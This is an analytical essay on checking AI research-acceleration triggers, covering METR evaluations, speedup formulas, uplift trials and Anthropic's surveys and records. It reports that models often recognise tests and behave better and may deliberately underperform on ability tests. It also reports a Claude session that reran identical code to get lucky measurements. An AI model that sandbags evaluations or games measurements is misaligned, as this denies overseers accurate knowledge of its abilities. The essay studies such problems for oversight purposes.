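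Models did much worse on the judgment tasks. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar".

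Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results, plausibly explains the difference. It has produced much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, but nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice. Evaluators prefer checkable tasks for the same reason developers do, so conventional test suites concentrate on the areas where models have improved most. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's move toward more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on them.

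But the new tasks are harder to quantify. METR has only a few judgment tasks, so it can't easily predict how quickly models will improve at them, and people have to score the results. Matt Putz of METR called such tasks "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Most of the human completion times for the long tasks are now estimates, because they are hard to measure. If three experts each tried a month-long task, METR would pay for three months of skilled work to get one data point, and one or more of the experts might fail.

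### Tests on real work

An evaluator can give a model tasks from the evaluator's own work instead of inventing them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes such a test of six models at the research group Epoch AI. None of them met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two in the title, which had the highest scores on Epoch's own capabilities index.

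Developers have found a similar gap. In November, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign them than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the difference from OpenAI's and Google's published figures. Naam puts the 80% time horizon for internal work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

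The real gap is probably smaller. Naam's benchmark figures for these models were converted from their scores on a capabilities index, not measured directly by METR. The people who timed METR's tasks were new to them, while an employee who estimates how long a job would take usually knows the code. Some of the assigned tasks may also have been impossible, as Naam discusses. But METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. Even a gap a tenth as large as Naam's would mean that models can complete tasks only about a third as long as the chart suggests.

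A third approach is to test people and models together. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models and had them all make the same training script run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older one, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight. The pilot compared two models on one task, so it doesn't show how much either would help a whole research program.

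### What model access leaves out

Clean test tasks can make a model look better than it would be at real research. Several limits on outside testing have the opposite effect, and an evaluator usually can't tell how much these effects cancel out.

Weak elicitation is the best known of these limits, and it affects developers too. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its own tests had lacked basic techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers, and best-of-N, which means making several attempts and keeping the best. Anthropic thought there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models. Still, if a company can miss standard techniques when testing its own models, an outsider who has had a model for two weeks can easily miss something too.

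Best-of-N also shows why computing budgets matter. If a model solves a problem in 30% of attempts, ten attempts will include at least one success 97% of the time. A time horizon reflects the chance of success on a single run, so a developer that runs ten agents on each problem can get far more out of the same model, provided it can pick out the attempt that worked. Developers can also run many more attempts than outsiders can. Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thinks AI companies use roughly 10,000 times as much computing power with their models as ordinary users do. That figure is rough, and a serious evaluator has a bigger budget than an ordinary user, but the difference between developers and evaluators is surely still large.

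An outside evaluator normally lacks the developer's codebase, internal tools and records of past experiments. OpenAI ran five self-improvement tests on GPT-6 Astra, and without these resources an outsider would need help to repeat the two closest to OpenAI's daily work. Even where an outsider could build its own version of a test, the results wouldn't confirm OpenAI's scores because the tasks would be different.

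What an evaluator can establish also depends on which model it gets to test. Companies have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell, and the in-house models are the ones that would speed up their research. Evaluators can test those models if the companies agree. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June. The November update covers only public models, so it can't establish whether a developer's best internal model has crossed a threshold. Even public models can go untested for a while. At one point METR had no published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

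METR's report for December to February also says that AI systems typically recognize when they are being tested and choose to behave better. That finding concerns behavior, but METR warns that capable models may hold back on tests of ability too. It has improved its automated monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance, and is considering highly realistic simulations, though it is unsure they are feasible. Reading a model's written reasoning should help, although the model might leave out its intentions.

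### Ruling a threshold in or out

Nearly all of these limits weaken the evidence from failures. If a model completes a research task without cheating, it can do that task, even if the computing budget was small and the scaffold was poor. But a failure doesn't establish that the model lacks the ability, because it may have needed better tools, more attempts or stronger incentives.

Outside tests are better at refuting a developer's claim that its model lacks a capability than at confirming it. Suppose Larkfield announces that its model can't reproduce a published machine-learning result. An evaluator who gets the model to do it has refuted the claim, and anyone else with access can repeat the demonstration. If the evaluator tries for two weeks and fails, the claim is somewhat more credible but still unconfirmed.

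Failures can still justify a fairly confident conclusion when they are consistent, the elicitation is good and the threshold is high. Anthropic's substitution clause is met only if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers. Designing evaluations is an ordinary part of AI research, and in November the METR researchers found no use for anything the models had designed. This is decent evidence that public models did not meet the clause at the time. It may soon be out of date, given the rating Opus 5.5 received, and it doesn't cover models that Anthropic hasn't released.

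When a model is closer to the threshold, failures become rarer and the verdict depends more on judgment. In February, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out its research threshold for Opus 4.6 and relied partly on a staff survey. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Crossing the threshold would have required a similar document, so Anthropic did much of the required work without settling whether Opus 4.6 had crossed it. This seems a sensible way to handle a test that can't give a clear negative, at least when the safeguard is a report, but it would be much harder with a safeguard as expensive as protecting a model from state-backed attackers.

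By September, outside testing had become a supplement to other evidence. METR (2026) relied primarily on background trends and information from Anthropic to assess Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who tracks AI research capabilities. METR also had ten business days to run the model, with its reasoning visible, on a small number of tests. One was an open-ended research project that ended in a written report, and another was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

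METR was open about this, and it probably reached a better-informed view than it could have from ten days of its own tests. But an outsider can't rerun a questionnaire. Capability-based triggers are supposed to have the advantage that an evaluator can check them with the model alone, but for the strongest models METR now depends on the developer's data for these triggers too.

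## Can a test result show how much research would speed up?

A test can show which tasks a model completes, but some capability-based triggers are based on a speedup instead. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic's threshold was a model that could compress two years of progress into one. Calculating a speedup from test results requires other numbers, most of which are about the company rather than the model.

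In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release to find out whether using the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had ten business days and five tasks for its own tests. It said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold. That caveat was right, because even perfect scores on the five tasks would not show whether Anthropic's research would go 1.2 times or three times as fast.

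### From faster researchers to faster progress

Suppose first that everyone agrees how much faster a model makes the researchers. They improve a company's algorithms by having ideas and testing them, and the testing takes computing power. A common way to model this is:

pace of algorithmic progress = L^a × K^(1 − a)

Here L is the labor uplift, K is the factor by which computing power for experiments has grown, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much labor matters relative to compute. If L and K both double, the pace doubles. If compute stays fixed, K is 1 and the pace is L^a. Economists call this formula a Cobb-Douglas function.

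In this formula, L is how many times faster everyone works. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes this from hiring L times as many people, which helps much less. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to putting researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside, and thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have sped up its research that much by hiring any number of people. Running a thousand copies of a model is closer to hiring a thousand people, so even a count of the tasks those copies complete doesn't translate directly into L.

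Better algorithms are only part of progress, because developers also train on more chips. The two multiply to give effective compute, so their growth rates add up (on a logarithmic scale). Let w be the share of past growth that came from algorithms. If AI speeds up algorithmic progress and nothing else, then:

overall speedup = w × L^a + (1 − w)

Suppose everyone accepts an evaluator's finding that Larkfield's new model would give a labor uplift of 6.25. With a = 0.5 and w = 2/3, algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, because 2.5 is the square root of 6.25. Overall progress is then 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3, or 2.0 times as fast, and Larkfield's twofold trigger fires. With the same model, staff and test results but a = 0.3, algorithms improve only 1.73 times as fast and overall progress is 1.5 times as fast, well below the twofold trigger.

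Cotra's November estimate runs the calculation backward, from a doubling of overall progress to the labor uplift it implies. For overall progress to double, algorithms have to improve (1 + w)/w times as fast, which is 2.5 if w is 2/3 and 3 if w is 1/2. Cotra gives exactly this range, 2.5 to 3. With a = 0.5, this gives a labor uplift of 6.25 to 9. (Cotra's own range starts at 4 because the size of the speedup, and AI's part in it, are uncertain.) Other values of a give very different answers:

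| Labor uplift needed to double overall progress | w = 1/2 | w = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.3 | 39 | 21 |
| a = 0.5 | 9 | 6.25 |
| a = 0.7 | 4.8 | 3.7 |

None of these values is unreasonable. Redwood Research prefers a = 0.55 and w = 2/3, which puts the required uplift at about 5.3, but considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for a. Kwa (2026) borrows the exponent of 0.55 but gets 3.5, because that figure is for doubling research progress alone, without the contribution of bigger training runs.

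An evaluator could rule out a doubling for every combination in the table by showing that the uplift was below 3.7, and could establish one for every combination by showing that it was above 39. Between those values, whether there is a doubling depends on a and w. According to Cotra, Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold uplift, which falls in this range.

Anthropic has used a number near the top of the table. In April 2026, its staff reported about a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, and the company estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research was very skeptical of this estimate. With its constants, a 40-fold gain would make overall progress more than five times as fast. But a = 0.3 and w = 1/2 give 39, and w = 1/2 matches Anthropic's policy example, where compute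 and algorithms each contribute a factor of three. Anthropic may well have reached its number some other way. Either way, more tests of Mythos Preview wouldn't have settled the disagreement.

The value of w depends partly on which improvements count as algorithmic. Anthropic's March 2025 estimate of 35-fold yearly growth included a factor of 3 for improvements after the main training run. If those improvements count as algorithmic, w is about 0.6, and with a = 0.5 the required labor uplift is about 7. If they don't, w is about 0.29 and the required uplift is about 20.

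The compute available for experiments probably won't stay fixed either. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a developer whose researchers have sped up has a strong incentive to increase its experiment compute in proportion, since researchers can't find out which ideas work without it. If Larkfield does this, a labor uplift of 2.5 together with 2.5 times the compute gives the same pace as an uplift of 6.25 alone. How much a model could speed up research then depends partly on how many chips the developer buys. Outsiders have mostly had to guess about a developer's compute, though Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measurement of how the company allocates its own.

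All of this describes the start of the speedup. After that, the speedup becomes harder to sustain, because researchers make the easier discoveries first and each further gain takes more work. Before AI contributed much, hiring and new chips roughly made up for this, and progress kept a steady pace. Faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner.

Suppose that Larkfield normally triples the efficiency of its algorithms once a year, that each tripling takes twice the research effort of the one before, and that hiring and new chips double its effort every year. AI then makes algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast. After three months, Larkfield is 0.625 of the way to the next tripling instead of 0.25. The work is now 2^0.625, or 1.54, times as hard, but hiring and chips have raised the effort only 2^0.25, or 1.19, times. To keep up this pace, AI has to supply the other 30% increase in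 effort. With a = 0.5, that takes 68% more labor uplift, so the uplift needed rises from 6.25 to about 10.5. After a year it would be 50.

These numbers are invented, though 10.5 happens to be close to the tenfold uplift that Cotra suggests for Anthropic today. The same labor uplift could be enough for a doubling in January but not in April, so an evaluator would need to know how long the developer had already been running at the faster pace.

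### Does scarce computing power cap the gains?

Under the formula above, enough labor can make algorithmic progress arbitrarily fast on a fixed number of chips. Many AI researchers doubt this. In the interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most researchers named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so abundant thinking wouldn't bring enormous speedups.

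Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives this objection a more precise form, using a formula that economists apply to labor and capital:

pace = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) sets how easily labor and compute can replace each other. As ρ approaches 0, this formula becomes the earlier one with a = 0.5. When ρ is negative and compute is fixed, even unlimited labor can't raise the pace above 2^(−1/ρ) times its current level. Researchers at Epoch AI used ρ = −0.4, an estimate from American manufacturing, which puts the ceiling at about six times the current pace. The ceiling would be 32 times at ρ = −0.2 and two times at ρ = −1.

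Forethought doubts that the manufacturing numbers apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas AI might multiply research labor by many powers of ten. They also reflect the effect of adding workers rather than making workers smarter. In addition, better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments.

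The world can run fewer experiments close in size to the largest models than it could ten years ago, because training runs have grown much faster than the supply of chips. A skeptic can argue that these are the experiments that matter, and that the compute they need doesn't fall. If they were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed. Forethought doesn't think it has, and considers a ρ between −0.2 and 0 most likely.

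This is a good argument against a very low ceiling, but direct evidence is poor. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and research compute from 2014 to 2024. As compute got cheaper relative to wages, the companies used more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which suggests that one can replace the other, since any value above 1 means the two are substitutes.

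But the largest models also grew, which made each near-frontier experiment more expensive relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they estimated the elasticity at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would produce no extra progress.

Both results come from the same 27 data points, and the data on research compute are mostly guesswork. The only public figure came from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. Each company could replace the guess with figures from its own accounts, but that would not settle which of the two models to use.

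For a twofold trigger, the dispute matters less than it does for predictions of runaway progress. If w is 2/3, algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast. That takes a labor uplift of 6.25 with ρ = 0, 7.7 with Forethought's lower figure of −0.2, and about 11 with Epoch AI's −0.4. These differences are smaller than those from changing a. But if ρ is near −1, no amount of labor would be enough. Economists' estimates for other industries go that low, but Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

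### From faster tasks to faster researchers

Finding the labor uplift is at least as hard. Suppose a test shows that a model makes coding eight times faster, and that researchers used to spend half their time on code. Under Kwa's formula for this case, the uplift depends on how well extra code can replace the rest of the job, such as thinking and running experiments. Researchers get 4.5 times as much done if it does so easily (an elasticity of 2), but only 2.2 times as much if it does so poorly (an elasticity of 0.5).

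Kwa's own estimate starts from a company record instead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day by the second quarter of 2026, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Starting from this output figure, the same two elasticities give nearly the same estimates, 2.91 and 2.75, because people decide how much code to write partly by how useful more code is to them. The amount they write therefore reflects some of that usefulness, which a coding test does not measure. Kwa settles on about 2.5. The main doubts are whether AI-written code is wordier and how much of it anyone needed, and Kwa thinks Anthropic's internal data could at least partly resolve them. Records of use may therefore be better than a test even for estimating what a model can do for researchers.

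An evaluator could also measure people directly, by letting them use AI on some tasks and not on others. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and for nearly every task a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

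Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

AI models at the time of the study had impressive benchmark scores, and earlier experiments with artificial coding tasks had found speedups of 21% and 56%. Anyone who used those results to predict the effect on these developers would have expected a speedup, but AI slowed them down. Becker and colleagues don't conclude that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would be.

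In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had taken part in the earlier trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less time for the 47 new recruits (15% less to 9% more). METR believes the true speedup was probably larger, because by then many developers didn't want to work without AI.

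Some developers refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done that way. Another avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken.

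The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI helped most, and would lose more as models improved. Shorter experiments with higher pay might fix some of this. A company could also require its own staff to take part, which an outside evaluator can't do, but the company would lose more work as its models improved.

METR's November pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 avoids the problem because everyone uses AI and only the model differs. But converting its result into a total labor uplift requires knowing how much Opus 4.6 helps compared with no AI, and developers no longer want to make that comparison.

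Time savings would overstate the uplift even if they were measured exactly. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the gain in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. People take on extra tasks because AI makes them quick. These tasks, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data, would take a long time by hand but add little value. Both self-reported figures may be too high, as the 2025 trial showed. With a = 0.5 and w = 2/3, a labor uplift of 3 would make overall progress about 1.5 times as fast, and an uplift of 1.4 only about 1.1 times.

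### Naming a job instead of a speedup

A developer can avoid this arithmetic by basing a trigger on the work a model can do. Anthropic's lower threshold in 2025 was based on entry-level research work, and its current substitution clause is based on the work of the whole research staff. Checking such a trigger doesn't require knowing a, w or how fast the easy discoveries are running out.

On September 23, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. METR had access to the model and some information from Anthropic. Outsiders can understand and dispute that conclusion, but the same evidence would hardly have supported an estimate of how much the model would speed up research.

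But the danger comes from the speed of progress, which is only loosely related to whether AI can do a whole job. Six weeks after METR reached that view of Mythos 5.2, it published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. A trigger set at full automation can therefore remain unmet while the pace of progress doubles.

Full automation also doesn't imply any particular speedup. Forethought estimates that it would initially make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. If w is 2/3, overall progress would be 1.7 to 22 times as fast. At the low end, a company could automate all its AI research without reaching a twofold trigger.

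A developer could name a more junior job in the trigger so that it fires earlier. How much a model that does junior work would speed up research depends on the company. At Larkfield, it might help a great deal if experiments are waiting for junior staff to write the code, but hardly at all if they are waiting for chips. The job also changes over time, since a junior researcher who now spends the day supervising AI agents isn't doing the same work as one in 2024. The developer would have to fix a list of tasks at the start and stick to it.

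A role can be defined so that it stays closer to what matters. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) uses a milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher. Roughly, a company reaches it when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. This milestone covers everything a research staff contributes but, like Cotra's thought experiment about firing the technical staff, it lacks the direct test that made a named job attractive.

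A fixed list of tasks is probably the better choice for an early trigger. Someone still has to estimate how much a model that can do those tasks would speed up research, but only once, when writing the trigger, rather than for every new model. The developer could show an evaluator its compute budget and staffing at that stage, and the two could agree on tasks that a model should master well before progress doubles. An outsider with access to the model could then do most of the checking, at least until the company's chip supply or way of working changed so much that the list needed replacing.

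## What do a developer's internal records reveal about realized speedup?

A usage-based trigger depends on how fast research has actually gone, so checking it requires the developer's own records rather than a list of tasks. Larkfield would have six kinds of record to look at: the code its staff produce, the share of the work that AI does, the experiments they run, their answers to surveys, the computing power spent on each gain in capability, and the scores of its successive models. All of them bear on realized speedup, but none measures it directly. Most of the examples come from Anthropic, which has published something about nearly all six kinds.

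A developer also has reason to overstate its figures to impress customers and investors, and reason to understate them to avoid setting off a trigger.

### Code output and AI's share of it

Code is the easiest output to count, but even the eightfold increase in merged code (changes added to the company's shared codebase) that Anthropic reported in June 2026 depends on several choices. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another. Output per engineer was flat through 2024 and rose in 2025, so including 2025 would raise the baseline and lower the multiple. Anthropic also refers to the "typical engineer", but Kwa takes the figure to be a mean, which a few people running dozens of agents can raise far above the typical engineer's output. The denominator is the number of people who have contributed code in the past twelve months. If Larkfield's sales staff start writing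 small scripts with AI, its output per contributor falls even though its researchers are working as fast as before.

The share of code that AI writes is even easier to misread. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic. The company's leaders have put the figure at 90% or more by also counting scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier claim of 90% and estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged code, but closer to 90% of all code that was even slightly useful. A company can therefore raise or lower its figure by choosing which code to count.

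The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If AI types 90% of Larkfield's code but typing never held the researchers up, research barely accelerates. The share of work that involves AI is an even looser measure. In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, staff estimated what percentage of their work "involves Claude", in bands of 20 points. Someone who asks Claude one question at the start of every task could truthfully choose the top band. Anthropic reported that staff used Claude in 60% of their work and felt 50% more productive.

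### What eight times the code implies

To convert the eightfold figure into a labor uplift, Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI has sped up nothing else. In the simplest model, the uplift is then 8 to the power of one half, or about 2.8.

Kwa also varied how easily code can replace other work, and calculated what else would have to be true for code output to have risen eightfold:

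| How easily code replaces other work (elasticity) | Implied speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding enormously faster for output still to rise eightfold. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller speedup is enough. The two effects nearly cancel. Anthropic could tell which row applies to it by checking how its researchers spend their time. Kwa rejects the top row because 3.5% is an implausibly small share of time to spend on code.

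However, the cancellation is a coincidence that depends on the increase in code being eightfold. At 20 times the code, the same formulas give an uplift of 3.4 for an elasticity of 0.5 and 6.0 for an elasticity of 2. The method will become less informative as AI writes more code.

The table also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, and adjusting for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. A middle value of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the recent growth, because output per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the baseline in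 two quarters, when AI was already writing most of the code.

Some of the new code is barely useful. For example, people at METR have had AI redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Nate Rush, a colleague who commented on Kwa's draft, thinks Kwa puts too much weight on a single metric. If AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has only around 2.5 times as much useful code, and the simplest formula gives an uplift of 1.6.

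Rush's numbers are guesses too, but Anthropic could replace them with measurements. It could have a model strip every unnecessary line from samples of old and new code and compare how much is left. It could also separate research code from product code, which contributes little to the next model.

### Experiments and work sessions

A count of experiments is easy to inflate, even though experiments seem closer to research progress than code does. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a session in which the model ran about 160 more experiments after it had finished optimizing some code. It gave most of them names like "grind" and "finalgrind", and was rerunning identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. A simple tally of the company's experiments would include all of them.

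A tally also counts a ten-minute test the same as a month-long run on thousands of chips. Larkfield could make its research look faster by counting every run its agents launch, or slower by counting only the large ones.

What records of people working with AI show depends on which sessions the company picks. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and had its models suggest a next step. A Claude model that could see how the session turned out preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic published both results and explained how it chose the moments, but it put the 20% figure in a footnote.

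### Staff surveys

A company asks about the speedup itself only in surveys. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that heavy users' estimates of their productivity gain had a median of twofold and a mean of more than threefold. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported estimates from 16 staff that ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%, which is again twofold. For Mythos Preview, the company reported a geometric mean of about fourfold.

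Anthropic described the Opus 4.6 estimates as more modest than those from earlier surveys of heavy users. Compared with Opus 4.5, the mean was lower but the median was not. If three people report working 1.3, 2 and 8 times as fast, the median is 2, the geometric mean is about 2.8 and the ordinary mean is about 3.8. A company could honestly publish any of these. The samples also differed, because Anthropic deliberately included people from infrastructure and maintenance roles for Opus 4.6.

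Redwood Research objected that the Mythos Preview card did not define the fourfold figure or give any details of the survey. It guessed, with low confidence, that AI helped Anthropic about as much as making everyone work 1.55 times as fast, and it believed that well-informed employees would also put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. In June, Anthropic explained that 130 people on its research teams had compared their output with what they would have produced without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower than they reported, because many may not have thought carefully about the biases involved.

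Redwood Research would rather survey a few employees who understand the different meanings of uplift than an unbiased sample of all employees. METR's survey of technical workers lends some support to this, since METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates. They may have learned to correct for the usual errors, though they may also get less out of AI. But a company that selects well-informed respondents could favor people who agree with it, so it would have to choose them before it knew their answers.

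### The February 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February relied heavily on a survey in rating the risk from automated research as very low. Anthropic's automated tests could no longer show that Opus 4.6 fell short of an entry-level researcher. The model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal suite. In another it scored 0.613, above the 0.6 threshold past which Anthropic had said it could not rule out entry-level ability.

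Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether there was a better-than-even chance that three months of work on scaffolding and tools would make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. It reported that none of them thought so. The staff said the model couldn't manage ambiguous week-long tasks by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organization needed to set priorities.

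METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why the survey result was weak evidence. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance would have produced the same result as sixteen who saw a 1% chance. Anthropic had also told staff at the top of the survey that the survey was a main input on whether to rule the higher safety level in or out, and had labeled the key table as covering capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could push people toward low answers.

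At first, five of the sixteen gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been judging an easier or different threshold, or had grown more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic did not follow up with the people whose answers implied low risk, so any misunderstandings in their answers stayed in the results.

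METR objected more broadly to Anthropic's inference from the survey, which was that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. METR argued that research could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people only chose the direction. A question about replacing junior staff might miss that speedup. METR suggested that Anthropic also track the efficiency of its algorithms and its spending on each input to research.

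METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion mainly because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research.

In April, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and four saw a 50% chance of one within three months. Anthropic didn't follow up with them this time, but said it suspected the numbers would fall if it did.

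### Model scores and computing power

The scores of successive models come closest to measuring the rate of progress, which is the subject of Anthropic's acceleration clause. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic placed about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks on a single scale and plotted its own best models over time. It then fitted two straight lines that met at a breakpoint and divided the later slope by the earlier one. Progress after the breakpoint was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on which of three models Anthropic used as the breakpoint. A company that wanted a lower or higher figure could therefore get it from the same data by choosing a different breakpoint.

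Only a few models lie on these lines, and most of the benchmarks were too easy to place Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest uncertainty. Later models also may not continue a bend. thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* points out that Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released soon after Mythos Preview, fell almost exactly on the old line. In June, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5 as being on the expected trendline, but readers can't tell how reassuring that is without knowing whether the trendline includes the jump to Mythos Preview.

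A developer can also compare these gains with the resources they required. Anthropic keeps plots that express each improvement as the extra computing power the previous model would have needed to match the new one. In February, its best estimate, made with "low confidence", was that exponential progress had been fairly steady for about a year.

Suppose that matching Larkfield's new model with its old methods would have taken nine times the computing power used to train the old model, but the company used only three times as much. Better methods account for the remaining factor of three. That factor covers only the final training run, not the experiments that led to those methods. If the experiments used five times as many chips as the year before, Larkfield needed less computing power to train a model of a given capability but more to do its research, and it could choose which of these facts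 to publish.

### How fast would research have gone without AI?

None of these records includes how fast research would have gone without AI, so someone has to estimate that pace to calculate a realized speedup. The pace before AI isn't a good guide, because Larkfield now has more chips and staff and has used up the easier ideas. According to the records, its models improve by 20 index points a year, up from 12 before AI. If the new chips and staff alone would have raised the pace to 16, AI has made research 25% faster. If harder problems would have lowered it to 8, AI has made research 2.5 times as fast.

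The same problem arises for single tasks. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't have been done otherwise, so the estimate doesn't measure time the company saved.

### Was it AI?

Even when the increase in pace is known, it has to be divided among its causes. Suppose AI quadruples Larkfield's research labor while the company quadruples its computing power for experiments, and the two matter equally. Either one alone would double the pace of algorithmic progress, and together they quadruple it. AI accounts for a third of the increase if it is counted first, taking the pace from 1 to 2, but two-thirds if it is counted second, taking the pace from 2 to 4. Perfect records would not settle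 which order is right. The realized speedup from AI is twofold if Larkfield would have bought the extra computing power anyway, but fourfold if it did so only because AI had given its researchers so much more to test.

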